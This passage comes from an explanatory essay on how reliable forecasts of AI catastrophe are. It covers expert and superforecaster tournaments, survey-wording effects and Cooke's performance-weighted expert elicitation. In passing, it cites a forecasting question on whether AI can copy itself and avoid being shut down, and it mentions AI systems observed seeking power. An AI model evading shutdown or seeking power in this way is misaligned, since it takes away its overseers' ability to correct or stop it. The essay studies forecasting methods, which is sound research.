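The specialists beat the base rates in every case except nuclear weapons over five years, where they tied. But only the nuclear specialists also beat the non-specialists. They gave the countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average chance of 72%, while the non-specialists gave them 52%. Tetlock and colleagues thought the underlying science might explain the difference between the topics, since people know much more precisely what it takes to build a bomb than what it takes to change a border.

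Over 25 years, forecasters overestimated the probability that nuclear weapons would spread by an average of six percentage points and underestimated the probability of border changes by three. So even people who answer in the same way and on the same scale can overestimate the chance of one rare event and underestimate the chance of another.

Most of the nuclear specialists' advantage came from telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. The researchers split the Brier score, where lower is better, into parts. The part for this sorting was 0.032 for specialists and 0.054 for the others, while the part for calibration was 0.002 and 0.003. Someone who estimates the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 has only one event, so there is nothing to sort. Their accuracy depends on whether the level of their estimate is right, and the specialists had hardly any advantage there.

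The study was small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the researchers admitted that they had chosen topics where forecasters had a fair chance of doing well. It also provides little evidence about probabilities below 1%, because the answer scale went up in steps of 10% and the researchers told people to answer zero if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the judgments were zero.

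A question from 1997 came closer to the problem of AI catastrophe. It asked forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. The specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, and the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear attack before 2007 would have made the others score better. They also pointed out that nobody will ever know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

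The specialists' averages were at least consistent across time periods. They gave a 5% chance over ten years, which at a constant annual hazard implies 12% over 25 years and 40% over 100, close to the 11% and 40% they gave. The others gave 13% over ten years, which on the same assumption implies 75% over a century, but they gave 42%.

### First scores from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers, so the organisers could begin to score the participants, whose estimates of AI catastrophe had differed widely. The questions covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

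The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

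By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result alone should shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives a factor of about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the questions were not independent. All four depended on how fast AI improved. The results are also evidence about who foresaw AI progress, and a person can expect rapid progress and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

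The two beliefs are connected, though. The experts on the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2030 was much more likely if AI progress was rapid. If the superforecasters of 2022 reasoned similarly, the speed of AI progress since then is a reason for them to raise their 0.01% estimate.

They underestimated some technological changes but overestimated others. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

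Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

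The Forecasting Research Institute explained that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. In the study of borders and nuclear weapons, the researchers had picked cases that might plausibly change, and the forecasters did better than the no-change rule.

The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose estimates of existential risk to trust, but it didn't. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, though, the comparison could easily have missed a modest relation. The next large group of questions ends in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will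 say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### When people can learn to judge probabilities

Some people become very good at judging probabilities. The best example in Wright and colleagues' review is US weather forecasters, whose personal estimates for some kinds of weather were more accurate than those from the statistical methods available in the 1980s. They forecast constantly and soon learn whether they were right. They also have a scientific model of the weather, plenty of data and long practice at putting numbers on their uncertainty.

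Seeing events repeatedly isn't enough to make people good at judging how often they happen. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands every week, but in one study they were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up. The researchers attributed this to dealers having no reason to pay attention to the odds, which they don't need to know to do their job.

Feedback can mislead people when their own actions affect the outcome. Wright and colleagues borrowed the example of a busy waiter who gives worse service to customers he expects to tip badly. When those customers tip badly, he concludes that he was right. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't change the weather.

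Forecasts of AI catastrophe could have the same problem in reverse. If a warning leads a company to delay a dangerous model and no catastrophe follows, the warning may look mistaken even if it prevented one.

AI forecasters therefore mostly lack the conditions that made the weather forecasters good. They have no repeated catastrophes to learn from, and no data on how often an AI accident or attack grows until it kills a tenth of humanity. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study also had few past cases, but they could ask whether a country had a weapons programme, whether it felt threatened and whether other countries could dissuade it. AI forecasters can track growing AI abilities and smaller incidents, but they don't have a comparably well-tested list of what comes before a catastrophe.

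An organiser can supply some of the other conditions by letting forecasters practise with probabilities, answer in a format they know and earn money for careful work. Friedman and colleagues noted that a single hour of training produced a lasting improvement in forecasters' scores in the Good Judgment Project. But those forecasters were answering questions about the next few months, and the organisers could soon check the results.

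Wright and colleagues concluded that when events are too far off to check, an analyst can only make sure that a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. But in their earlier experiments, people whose probabilities were more consistent were no better calibrated than the rest.

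## How much does the answer depend on the wording and on who is asked?

Someone with a settled belief about the chance of an AI catastrophe should give roughly the same number however a researcher asks for it, but many people don't have one. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament changed the form of one question, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000 among the same members of the public.

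### Two percent or one in 30 million

Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates online. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he at first wondered whether the organisers had learned anything by asking the other two groups.

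The researchers then asked the same people again with a different form. It listed about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

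AI's share of the danger changed little, from 40% on the first form to 50% on the second. These figures come from dividing one median by the other. Respondents seem to have had a view about how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of how large any of these dangers is.

The second form changed two things, and either could have lowered the answers. One was the odds format. On a percentage scale, 1% looks like the smallest possible answer, and going lower requires decimals. With "1 in X", moving from a thousand to a million takes only three more zeros. People also tend to see percentages used for elections or rain, and odds used for lotteries.

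The other change was the list of examples. It may have taught people what very small probabilities mean, but people may also have inferred from it what size of answer the researchers expected. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the examples with the lowest probabilities, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger was unsure whether these respondents were badly calibrated or just trying to say that the risk is very low.

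So the examples matter, but the follow-up doesn't show how much of the drop they caused. A cleaner experiment would divide people at random into four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds. In each pair, one group would see rare events as examples and the other ordinary ones, such as rolls of a die. Random assignment would also remove a third difference, which is that everyone who filled in the second form had already thought about the question once.

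The lower answers are not obviously better. A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100 would be hard to justify. It is about one in a billion per year, and it has to cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

An employee of the institute that ran the tournament, writing in a personal capacity, thought its main participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the answer by a factor of 600. When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second form on either group.

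The institute did plan to study the problem. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, described a long-known inconsistency, that people usually ignore a very unlikely event but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. The institute wanted to test whether good forecasters contradict themselves on such questions, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. In his later interview, Karger reported early results from an experiment that his collaborator Pavel Atanasov led with a few hundred people. Some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

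### Professionals and response scales

Older experiments suggest that even experts' answers depend on the scale they are given. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving a mental hospital. The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale offered more small probabilities to choose from. This happened even after they were taught how to make such judgments, and also when they answered in frequencies (10 out of 100) instead of probabilities (10%). The clinicians were trained to assess such cases, whereas AI experts have never seen an AI catastrophe.

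The clinicians also gave lower estimates on average when they answered in frequencies. Yet they saw a patient described as having a 2-in-10 chance of violence as much more dangerous than one described as having a 20% chance. Frequencies can therefore lower people's estimates and also make a given estimate sound more alarming.

It isn't clear that odds or frequencies are easier to understand, either. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes weather experiments in which Joslyn and Nichols found, contrary to earlier research, that people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. Other participants had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few mistakes when told the chance of winds above that speed and many more when told the chance of winds below it, although either number can be worked out from the other.

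*A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2000) compared four ways of stating a probability. About 200 people, roughly half of them veterans and their relatives and half university staff and students, judged the probabilities of six events. They used a "1 in X" form, two ordinary lines from impossible to certain, and a line with a drawing of a magnifying glass that enlarged the part between 0 and 1%. The researchers checked whether people's answers matched their ranking of the events, whether the answers were similar two weeks later, and whether people could use each form correctly. The "1 in X" form did worst on all three, and the magnified line did about as well as the ordinary ones.

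The magnifier made a large difference to estimates for very unlikely events. The median estimate of the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets was about 1% on the ordinary line and about 1 in 100,000 on the magnified one. The magnified answer was much closer to the truth, since far fewer than one parent in a hundred has sextuplets. Estimates for likely events, such as catching a cold within a year, stayed the same.

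In *Assessing Small Non-zero Perceptions of Chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) asked people about swine flu in two steps. People first marked their chance of catching the disease, and of dying from it if they did, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% then got a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people ended up at exactly zero, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes and reported behaviour.

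These measures show whether a form lets people express what they believe, not whether the belief is accurate. But the experiments give a reason to avoid the "1 in X" format of the organisers' second survey. It produced the largest change in the estimates of extinction, and people in Woloshin's study found it the hardest to use.

### Wording in surveys about AI

The 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers randomly assigned its respondents to several versions of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes the most general version, which asked for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

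A second version asked about the same outcome, but only if it happened because people could not control advanced AI systems. This is one way for the first event to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet the median was 10%. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. Mentioning a loss of control may have raised the estimates by bringing a vivid story to mind, much as thinking about an unlikely event can make it seem more probable. Listing or splitting the causes of an event can have a similar effect. A third version added a deadline of 100 years, and its median was 5%, the same as for the first version, which had no deadline.

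Wording also affected the forecast dates on which risk estimates depend. The same researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. The two questions differ in meaning, but the difference is small enough that it is hard to explain a 69-year gap.

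Some surveys ask people to choose a range instead of writing in a number, which limits the answers they can give. Kestin and Soares adapted the general question for the audience of a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. They offered seven options, the lowest of which was "under 5%", and counted that option as 2.5% when calculating averages. If someone believed the chance was 0.3%, their answer would have been counted as more than eight times that. The median answer before the talk was in the middle option, 40–60%.

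The options may also have influenced the results of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity. An expert with no firm view who spread her probability evenly would have given each level 20%, including the worst. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of the worst level was 21.5%. This doesn't prove that anyone answered that way, but an unsure expert asked only for the probability of a catastrophe would have had no such reason to start from 20%.

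### Who is on the panel

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk and also co-wrote the survey. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both before and after the 13-minute talk and about 50 minutes of discussion. Their median rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares had asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may also have raised the answers.

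The 2022 tournament also had a selection effect, though a less obvious one. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a major danger. People may have joined the movement because they were already worried about AI, or become worried after joining. Either way, a different recruitment method might have produced a different median for the experts.

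Superforecasters sometimes give high probabilities of harm from AI. In LEAP's 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, above the median expert's 62% and the public's 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were the least worried of the three groups about extinction from AI. These results are compatible, because someone can expect AI accidents and still doubt that one could kill everybody.

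Estimates also vary enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. The tournament's published data contain 163 estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. The other 156 had a median of about 1% and a low of one in 100 billion, and the middle 90% of them ranged from roughly one in a million to 37%.

The 29 AI experts' answers for 2100 were closer together. Apart from two outliers, they were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. For 2030, however, the answers covered about ten orders of magnitude, so the highest was billions of times the lowest. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, but the median would be the same whether the answers below it were one in a million or one in a trillion, so it doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

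Karger and colleagues found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The researchers suspected that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong.

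### Eight weeks of argument

The groups moved a little closer during the 2022 tournament. In their first, private forecasts, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger did not put much weight on the change, since news during those months could have caused it.

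*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive debate that the institute held in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much about AI risk. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts. The institute found the worried experts through the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the debate and the median worried expert spent 31.

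Both groups forecast an "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under a trillion dollars a year. The worried group's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

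The project also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Such questions rarely do more, and the reason is mathematical. People whose beliefs are consistent cannot expect evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have moved it already. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%, and the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%. The same is true of a sceptic, so if both give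 the event the same probability, they should expect to be as far apart on average afterwards as before, unless the sceptic might end up the more worried of the two. A question can narrow the gap on average only if they disagree about what the answer will be, and Morris noted that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had agreed on many of the short-run questions.

The two groups also looked for different evidence. The worried participants mostly wanted to know whether AI safety research would succeed. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, but new lethal technologies or AI systems observed seeking power would have moved them. For both groups, a change of mind among their own peers would have been one of the most informative events.

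How far apart they were depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Worried group (median) | Sceptics (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI causes extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

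The sceptics' estimate rose about eightfold when the question no longer required extinction or a permanent collapse, so part of the disagreement was about whether humanity would recover from a terrible disaster. Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (medians of 88% and 90%). But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450.

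The numbers also don't show how worried people felt. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist while putting the chance of extinction from AI at about 15%.

### Are the estimates consistent over time?

LEAP's panelists disagree with one another, but their median forecasts are consistent in the basic sense that the cumulative probability rises over time, from 0.3% by 2030 to 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The implied annual hazard is nearly constant. It is slightly higher from 2031 to 2050, but that may come from rounding. If the median for 2050 had been 1.5% instead of 2%, the hazard would have been lower in those years than in the periods before and after.

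The nearly constant hazard hides a large difference between the panel's scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Converting the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published for each scenario gives these annual hazards:

| Period | Slow progress | Overall estimate | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.018% | 0.067% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.046% | 0.086% | 0.21% |
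| 2051 to 2100 | 0.020% | 0.062% | 0.11% |

In the rapid scenario, AI may not match the best humans until 2030, yet the experts' answers imply as much danger before then as in the two decades after. The experts may believe that the transition is the most dangerous time, or some of them may have entered 1% for 2030 because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. Asking the same people again on a magnified scale would help distinguish these explanations.

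The overall estimate should be the average of the scenario estimates, weighted by the probability of each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only scenarios, the medians for 2030 would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, those for 2050 would imply 25%, and those for 2100 would imply 38%. These percentages should be equal, since the scenarios describe what happens by 2030. The difference could come from rounding or from LEAP's moderate scenario, which this calculation leaves out.

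But a panel's medians can violate such rules even if every member's estimates follow them. Suppose one expert sees no risk before the end of 2030 and a 6% chance of catastrophe between 2031 and 2050. A second sees a 6% chance by the end of 2030 and none afterwards, and a third gives 1% to each period. Their totals by 2050 are 6%, 6% and 2%. The median is 1% for each period but 6% for the two together. Anyone who saw only the medians would think the experts had been inconsistent, though each of them was consistent.

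LEAP's rising medians are also no evidence about the quality of the estimates, because the medians must rise if every expert gives a higher probability for 2050 than for 2030. To find out whether the experts are consistent, an analyst has to do the arithmetic for each person before looking at the group. The institute did this for AI's share of all catastrophic risk by dividing each respondent's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

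## Do questions with known answers show whose estimates to trust?

Experts can be consistent and still be wrong, so anyone who uses their estimates needs another way to decide whom to trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed one in the 1980s, called the classical model. He asks experts about the quantity he needs, and also asks them seed questions, which are about quantities in their field that they don't know but he knows or will soon learn. Each expert's answers to the seed questions determine how much weight that expert gets in the final estimate. The method has a good record with measurable quantities, but hardly anyone has tested whether it can identify people who are good at judging probabilities below one percent.

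### From answers to weights

Experts in a classical-model study give three values for each quantity instead of a single best guess. They think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a seed question from a study of food poisoning: how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016? An expert might answer 50, 250 and 900. The true number was 200, between her lowest and middle values.

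The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be these expected shares, and *s*₁ to *s*₄ the shares of true values that actually fell in each range over *N* seed questions. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, measure the mismatch with

*D* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)],

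where an empty range adds nothing. If the shares match exactly, *D* is zero. Even a well-calibrated expert will have some mismatch by chance, and with many independent seeds her *D* follows a known curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's statistical accuracy score is the chance that a well-calibrated person would have a *D* at least as large as hers. A score near zero means that her stated probabilities are probably wrong.

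Suppose two experts answer the same ten seed questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected, out of ten | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

For expert A,

*D* = 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 4) ≈ 10.6,

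which gives a score of about 0.014. Expert B's *D* is 1.5 and her score is about 0.68. Expert A was overconfident. Five of the ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges, and she should have expected only one.

Someone could get a high accuracy score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the classical model also rewards experts for being informative. For each question the analyst marks out a scale that includes every expert's values and the true value, and adds 10% at each end. If an expert's four ranges cover the shares *r*₁ to *r*₄ of that scale, her information score is

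*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄),

averaged over the seeds. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give examples on a scale from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 scores about the same as the second, although her 90% range is three times as wide, because she puts nearly half of her probability between 15 and 17. When the answers span more than four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane recommend a logarithmic scale.

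An expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy score times her information score, or zero if her accuracy score is below a cutoff. Cooke showed that with such a cutoff, experts who answer many questions can expect the most weight if they state what they believe. Analysts often set the cutoff at 0.05, or try several and keep the one that gives the best-scoring combination of the experts' estimates.

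If the two experts in the example are equally informative, B gets 98% of the weight and A gets 2%. Narrower ranges wouldn't help A much, because information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Even if A were three times as informative as B, she would get only 6%, and with an accuracy cutoff of 0.05 she would get nothing.

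The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities. Suppose B sees a 5% chance that a river will rise more than four metres, and A sees a 50% chance. With weights of 98% for B and 2% for A, the combined chance is 5.9%. With equal weights it is 27.5%. The analyst should average the probabilities rather than the values. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely.

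### How much the weights help

Cooke and Goossens collected the results of 45 panels, in which 521 experts made 67,001 judgments on subjects such as crane accidents, volcanoes and share options. In 27 panels, the performance-weighted combination scored better on the questions with known answers than both the best single expert and an equally weighted combination. In another 15, it gave all the weight to one expert. Equal weights did best in one panel. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 later studies.

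Those comparisons are biased towards performance weights, because the researchers used the same seeds to set the weights and to judge them. A fairer test would use the quantities the study was meant to estimate, but researchers seldom learn their true values. They did in a Dutch study in which five portfolio managers and risk analysts estimated property rents. The seeds were office rent indices for large cities, and the rents of their firm's buildings became known a year later. On the seeds and the buildings together, the performance-weighted combination had an accuracy score of 0.82 and the equal-weighted one 0.005, but the equal-weighted middle values were slightly closer to the true ones.

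For most studies the best available check is cross-validation, in which the analyst uses some of the seeds to set the weights and scores the result on the others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi did this for 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seeds. They used about 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights and repeated the test for every possible choice of those seeds, or 45 tests for a study with ten seeds. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be about one in five million.

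The size and source of the advantage are less impressive. Performance weights typically made the combined score 1.63 times as high, but the gain came from narrower ranges, and accuracy fell slightly. The average accuracy score on the held-out seeds was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. So equal weights already produced well-calibrated ranges. Narrower ranges help an engineer who needs to know how high to build a dike, but they matter less for a single probability of AI catastrophe, where the question is whether the estimate is too high or too low.

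Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. When they averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as with the median of the equal-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their probabilities. Switching from equal weights to performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%. An earlier version of the analysis, in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), had ratios of 1.58 and 1.29, which imply that the switch reduced the error by 18%.

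The differences between experts were real, though. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, and in the 2019 version the best and worst experts in a panel generally differed by at least four orders of magnitude. To test whether this was luck, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members, 1,000 times for each study. If the experts were equally skilled, the real panel should look like one of the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, and chance alone would produce only two or three such studies. The researchers estimated that the experts in about a fifth of the studies might still be equally good or equally bad.

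### Ten questions are not many

A typical panel gets about ten seed questions, which is too few for the chi-square curve to be accurate. For the two experts in the example, we can calculate exact scores from the probabilities of all possible results. Expert A's score is about 0.0095 instead of 0.014, and expert B's is about 0.93 instead of 0.68. In this case the correction strengthens the conclusion, raising B's share of the weight from 98% to 99%.

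Small differences between good scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give the same answers to ten seeds, except that one gets four middle values exactly right. The more exact expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the middle value as part of the range below it. They therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05. But the weights depend on these differences, so the less exact expert would get about twice the weight. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds, although Cooke originally suggested eight to ten.

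The weights can also change completely if the analyst leaves out a few seed questions. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi calculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Only eight experts received weight in any of these calculations, and seven of them received no weight in some and all of it in others. The researchers concluded that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the weights in any particular study.

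Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, made the best-known criticism in 2008. He removed one seed at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested the combination on the removed seed. Performance weights won in only nine of 14 studies, and luck alone would produce at least that many wins about a fifth of the time. Cooke replied in an interview (Nane and Hanea 2021, in *Building on Foundations*) that removing one seed can change an expert's score by a factor of two or three. He said this helps the experts who did badly on that seed, so the test gives too much weight to the people most likely to get it wrong. A team led by Eggstaff tested 62 studies using every possible division of the seeds between setting the weights and testing them, and performance weights won in 72% of the studies.

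Other researchers got less favourable results with their own software. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, argued that errors explained some of these results, and pointed out that only Eggstaff's program had been checked against the standard one. His objections seem fair, but performance weights did worse than equal weights in one study in his own comparison. That study, of Vesuvius, used eight seed questions to set the weights and eight to test them, and Eggstaff's program gave performance weights a combined score of 0.23 and equal weights 0.38. Cooke and his collaborators have done most of the published validation, though he has made the data available to everyone.

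More seeds don't help much if the same cause affects their answers. The accuracy score assumes the seeds are independent, but the 16 in the Dutch property study were rents in four cities over four quarters. Only four of the 16 true values were above the equal-weighted middle value. If a weak property market lowered rents in all four cities, an expert who happened to be pessimistic about that market would have looked well calibrated.

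Poorly chosen seed questions may also fail to test what the experts know. In a study of space debris, analysts asked experts how many pieces entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost randomly. General knowledge questions can't replace questions from the experts' own field, because people's scores on them don't predict how well they do in that field.

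Even a good score on the right subject may not mean that an expert knows anything useful. Traders who estimated the next day's opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange had excellent accuracy scores because they knew how uncertain they were, but they predicted the level no better than a historical average did.

Two studies from 2025 answer some of the criticisms. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) tests five measures of accuracy on the data from the 49 studies, because the usual measure ignores where in a range the true value falls. Performance weights were more accurate than equal weights on four of the five, and the fifth measure didn't detect important biases. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on Cooke's formula, but the comparison doesn't solve the problem of having few seed questions.

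Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, responded to the idea that a large crowd is better than a few well-chosen experts. Of the 107 panels run by then, he analysed 40 that each had at least ten experts and ten seed questions. Averaging the experts' middle values gave an average error of about 23,000 times the true value, compared with 6.3 times for the expert with the best accuracy score in each panel. A few very large misses dominate the average, so this gap is not a reliable measure of how much scoring helps. Cooke showed that such averages do not converge as the number of forecasts grows. In the 49 studies since 2006, where the researchers combined whole distributions, the average error was 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights.

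Cooke also found that agreement between experts did not guarantee accuracy. Experts whose estimates were closest to the others' tended to score better in panels that were accurate overall, but worse in inaccurate panels. If most members of an AI panel gave similar probabilities, that alone would not be a reason to trust them.

### Nuclear accidents

The classical model owes much of its development to nuclear safety, where engineers had to estimate the chances of accidents that had never happened. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that nuclear elicitation went through three generations. In the first, a 1975 US study published every expert's answers, which differed enormously, but didn't explain clearly how the analysts had turned them into the final figures. Second-generation studies recorded the experts' reasons and weighted everyone equally. The best known is NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory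 Commission's 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five power plants. Third-generation studies were the first to score the experts on seed questions.

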